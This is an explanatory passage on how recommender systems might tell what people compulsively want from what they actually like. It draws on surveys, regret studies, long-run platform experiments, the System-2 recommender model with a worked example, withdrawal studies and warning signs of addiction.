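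For 14 days, Bakhshi and colleagues used predicted answers to the last question in ranking. People pressed "not interested" less often (by 2.6 percentage points) and opened the app very slightly more. The researchers acknowledge that two weeks can't establish lasting value.

A rating given days later is less affected by the pull of the moment, although memory is selective. According to Arab News, YouTube has used a large continuing survey to predict which videos people would rank among the best they had watched recently. Ratings repeated over weeks can also correct a first impression. In the chatbot trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who discussed personal topics rated the chatbot 3.9 points more likeable in the first session than people who discussed politics did. That advantage shrank with each session, and over the whole month the personal-topics group rated the chatbot about 4 points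 less helpful.

Some platforms ask people about their last session when they start the next one. People who disliked the app enough to quit never see the question, so the average answer can look better than it should.

Asking about regret is more pointed. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking Facebook's rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". YouTube has a similar worry about watch time. A post on its blog admits to late nights spent on random videos instead of a language lesson, and says the company doesn't want viewers to regret what they watch.

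In 2021 Hyunsung Cho and colleagues logged how 29 people used four social apps for a week and asked them which uses they regretted. People regretted some features of an app more than others, partly based on what they could have been doing instead. So regret is not a measure of low pleasure, since someone can enjoy a whole film and still regret the lost sleep. People may also feel guilty only because they think they should.

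### Choices away from the cue

People can also tell an app what they want before it shows them something tempting. YouTube lets viewers choose topics, remove videos they aren't interested in and clear their history. These choices are evidence of what people want on reflection, but they are rare. Cunningham and colleagues report that, apart from following accounts, at most a few percent of users on most platforms use such controls.

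According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on themselves, while 35% left them hidden when Meta hid them by default. Neither figure shows how many people would rather not see likes, because people who leave a setting alone may not care or may not know it exists.

Complaints are still useful, even though few people make them. Facebook trained a model on actions such as pressing the X in the corner of a post, and used its predictions in ranking. People then rated posts as more worth their time (by 3.3%), and viral inflammatory posts fell by 8 to 10%. But platforms have to watch for abuse, because some users report or block posts to bury them for everyone.

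Choosing ahead of time has a similar effect to choosing away from a cue. Katherine Milkman and colleagues found in 2010 that customers of an online grocer ordered more vegetables and less ice cream when delivery was further off. Even a short delay can help. The app *one sec* makes people pause when they open a distracting app and offers them the chance to back out. David Grüning and colleagues reported in 2023 that people backed out 36% of the time.

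An app that learns from choices people make in advance may learn what they think they should watch, which may not be what they enjoy. Someone who queues up five documentaries on Sunday may be tired on Thursday and enjoy a comedy more. The Sunday choice is therefore not necessarily a better measure of liking than the Thursday one.

### Short-run use and long-run return

Platforms have found that a change can reduce use at first and increase it later, and Cunningham and colleagues collected the results of several such changes. YouTube originally recommended videos by clicks, then added watch time in 2012 after it learned that people often clicked without watching. It later added surveys that ask viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and its *Recommendations* page still lists satisfaction surveys as a signal.

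| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube added watch time to clicks | Views fell 20% at once | More people kept coming back |
| YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the comparison group's after three months |
| Facebook removed some quality rules for a random group | Posts seen up about 0.4% after a month | Overall activity lower after two years |

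Companies typically test a change for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. A test that short would probably have favored the wrong decision in each of these cases, even for a company that cared only about use.

These results show that clicks and return visits carry different information, which a learner might be able to use. They don't show that people enjoyed YouTube more in the third month, because long-run use is still pursuit. The trade-off also isn't universal, since Meta's interest survey raised both ratings and engagement.

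### The System-2 recommender

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) try to tell wanting from liking in *System-2 Recommenders*. The title refers to a popular division of thinking into a fast, impulsive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. They apply the two choosers from Kleinberg and colleagues' model to the decision to open an app, not the decision to keep scrolling.

In their model, each visit makes another visit more likely, for two reasons. Moreish content leaves an urge to return that fades quickly. Content that was useful to the person, in the broad sense of serving their goals, leaves a reason to return that fades slowly. The rate at which the person starts new visits is

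rate = μ + the sum, over all past visits, of a₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + a₂β₂e^(−β₂s)

Here s is the time since a past visit, and μ is how often the person would open the app regardless of past visits. Each past visit causes, on average, a₁ extra visits through impulse and a₂ through usefulness. The two effects fade at rates β₁ and β₂, and β₁ must be larger than β₂ in the model.

Suppose a₁ and a₂ are both 0.25, β₁ is 4, β₂ is 1 and time is in days. One visit then adds this much to the rate of new visits per day:

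| Time since the visit | From impulse | From usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 1 day | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 2 days | 0.0003 | 0.03 |

The effects can be distinguished by when the visits happen, because nearly all the impulsive returns come within the first day. Counting visits would not be enough, since each effect eventually adds about a quarter of a visit.

To connect this to what the person watched, the system describes each video by a list of numbers and each person by two lists, one for what draws them on impulse and one for what they find useful. The better a visit's videos match a list, the larger the corresponding value, a₁ or a₂, is for that visit. The system searches for the lists and fading rates that make the person's actual visit times most probable, then ranks videos by the usefulness list alone. It doesn't use clicks or watch time to estimate what a person values,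 though they can help describe the videos.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with enough data, this search finds the right answer if the two effects fade at different rates and the person has seen a wide enough variety of content. They also assume that what the app shows does not depend on when the person visited before. This is a strong assumption, since a real feed changes in response to each visit.

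The method was tested only on simulated people who behaved exactly as the model says. Its estimates improved with more data, and ranking by estimated usefulness gave people as much benefit as the simulation allowed. Ranking by the sum of the two lists, a stand-in for engagement, gave close to half that benefit even when the lists conflicted only slightly. When the two effects faded at the same rate, the method could not tell them apart.

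It also needs a lot of data. In the test of fading rates, the simulated person made about a million visits, which would take 280 years at ten a day. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling people who behave alike, but that assumes the system already knows which people those are.

The more serious objection is that the method only separates a fast effect from a slow one, and it has to assume that the slow one reflects what the person values. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Addiction violates this one, because people relapse months after their last dose and sensitization can last for years. If someone kept returning to a casino after long gaps, the system could infer that gambling had lasting value for them and recommend more of it. A cue can also revive an urge at full strength long after the last visit, which an effect that only fades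 can't represent.

Agarwal and colleagues say they don't model long-term addictive behaviour. They cite evidence that people tend to stay with services that benefit them, so they expect their method to be right more often than ranking by engagement. That is plausible for most videos and most people, but the method would fail those who return out of addiction, the people who most need protecting. It can also undervalue a useful video, because someone who learns from it how to fix a tap may be very grateful and have no reason to return.

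*Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) has the same weakness. It assumes that people use an app more when they get more out of it and that interest declines with extended use, so a well-timed break can increase engagement in the long run. By this standard, a break that left a gambler keener to gamble would count as a success.

### Taking access away

The best test of whether people are better off with something is randomized withdrawal, in which researchers take it away from people chosen at random. In a study by Allcott and colleagues, for example, volunteers felt slightly better without Facebook.

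How people feel in the first days without something can mislead a learner. A smoker without cigarettes is miserable at first, and so is someone who has lost a friend. A learner that measured only that misery would conclude that both had lost something good for them. How people feel without something can also partly reflect isolation, as it would for a student who left Instagram while her friends stayed.

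Averages can also hide larger effects on some users. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking usually move well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months, but they point out that an average change of 1% may be a 10% change for a tenth of users.

Platforms already remove features for randomly chosen users. From 2016, Twitter kept a group of users on a newest-first feed, and they saw about 38% fewer tweets a day than other users. Published results from such groups mostly cover how much people used the platform and what kind of content they saw. With little extra effort, platforms could also ask these people whether they missed the feature.

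### Bodily and neural measures

Liking is hard to read directly from people's bodies. Berridge's laboratory does this with rats by measuring taste reactivity, but that method works only for tastes, and people's faces are less reliable. People smile to be polite and often sit expressionless through a film they love. The electrodes that Korb and colleagues used can detect movements too small to see, but even in their laboratory the link between smiling and liking was noisy. Sweating can't distinguish a win from a loss that a slot machine presents as a win.

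Brain scans have trouble separating wanting from liking because the two overlap in the nucleus accumbens. Researchers found the hedonic hotspots by injecting drugs into rats' brains, and they can't do the same in healthy people to check what a human scan shows. PET scanners can measure dopamine, but dopamine is a better guide to wanting than to liking, and people can't wear a scanner in daily life.

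### A pattern that should raise suspicion

Any one signal can fail, so a learner does better to look for several that agree. They can reasonably suspect wanting without liking when someone pursues a thing more and more while their ratings of it stay flat or fall, pursues it mainly when cues are present, and loses interest without regret once access ends. The man at the slot machine fits this pattern, since he plays for longer without enjoying it more, the jingle draws him in, and he doesn't miss gambling when his doctor lowers the dose.

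Kirk and colleagues found part of this pattern in 23% of participants, whose sadness at parting rose while their liking fell. This was more common among people who discussed personal topics with a warm chatbot than among those who discussed politics with a cold one, with about one extra case for every 11 people. But the trial did not test cues or check whether the sadness lasted after people lost access.

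The pattern is a warning sign but not proof, because harmless things can produce it. An accountant uses tax software more each spring, likes it no better, opens it when a reminder arrives and forgets it in May. She isn't addicted to it. Severe addictions may also not fit the pattern. Someone who has given up heroin may crave it for years, so a learner that waited for interest to fade when access ends would miss the addiction.
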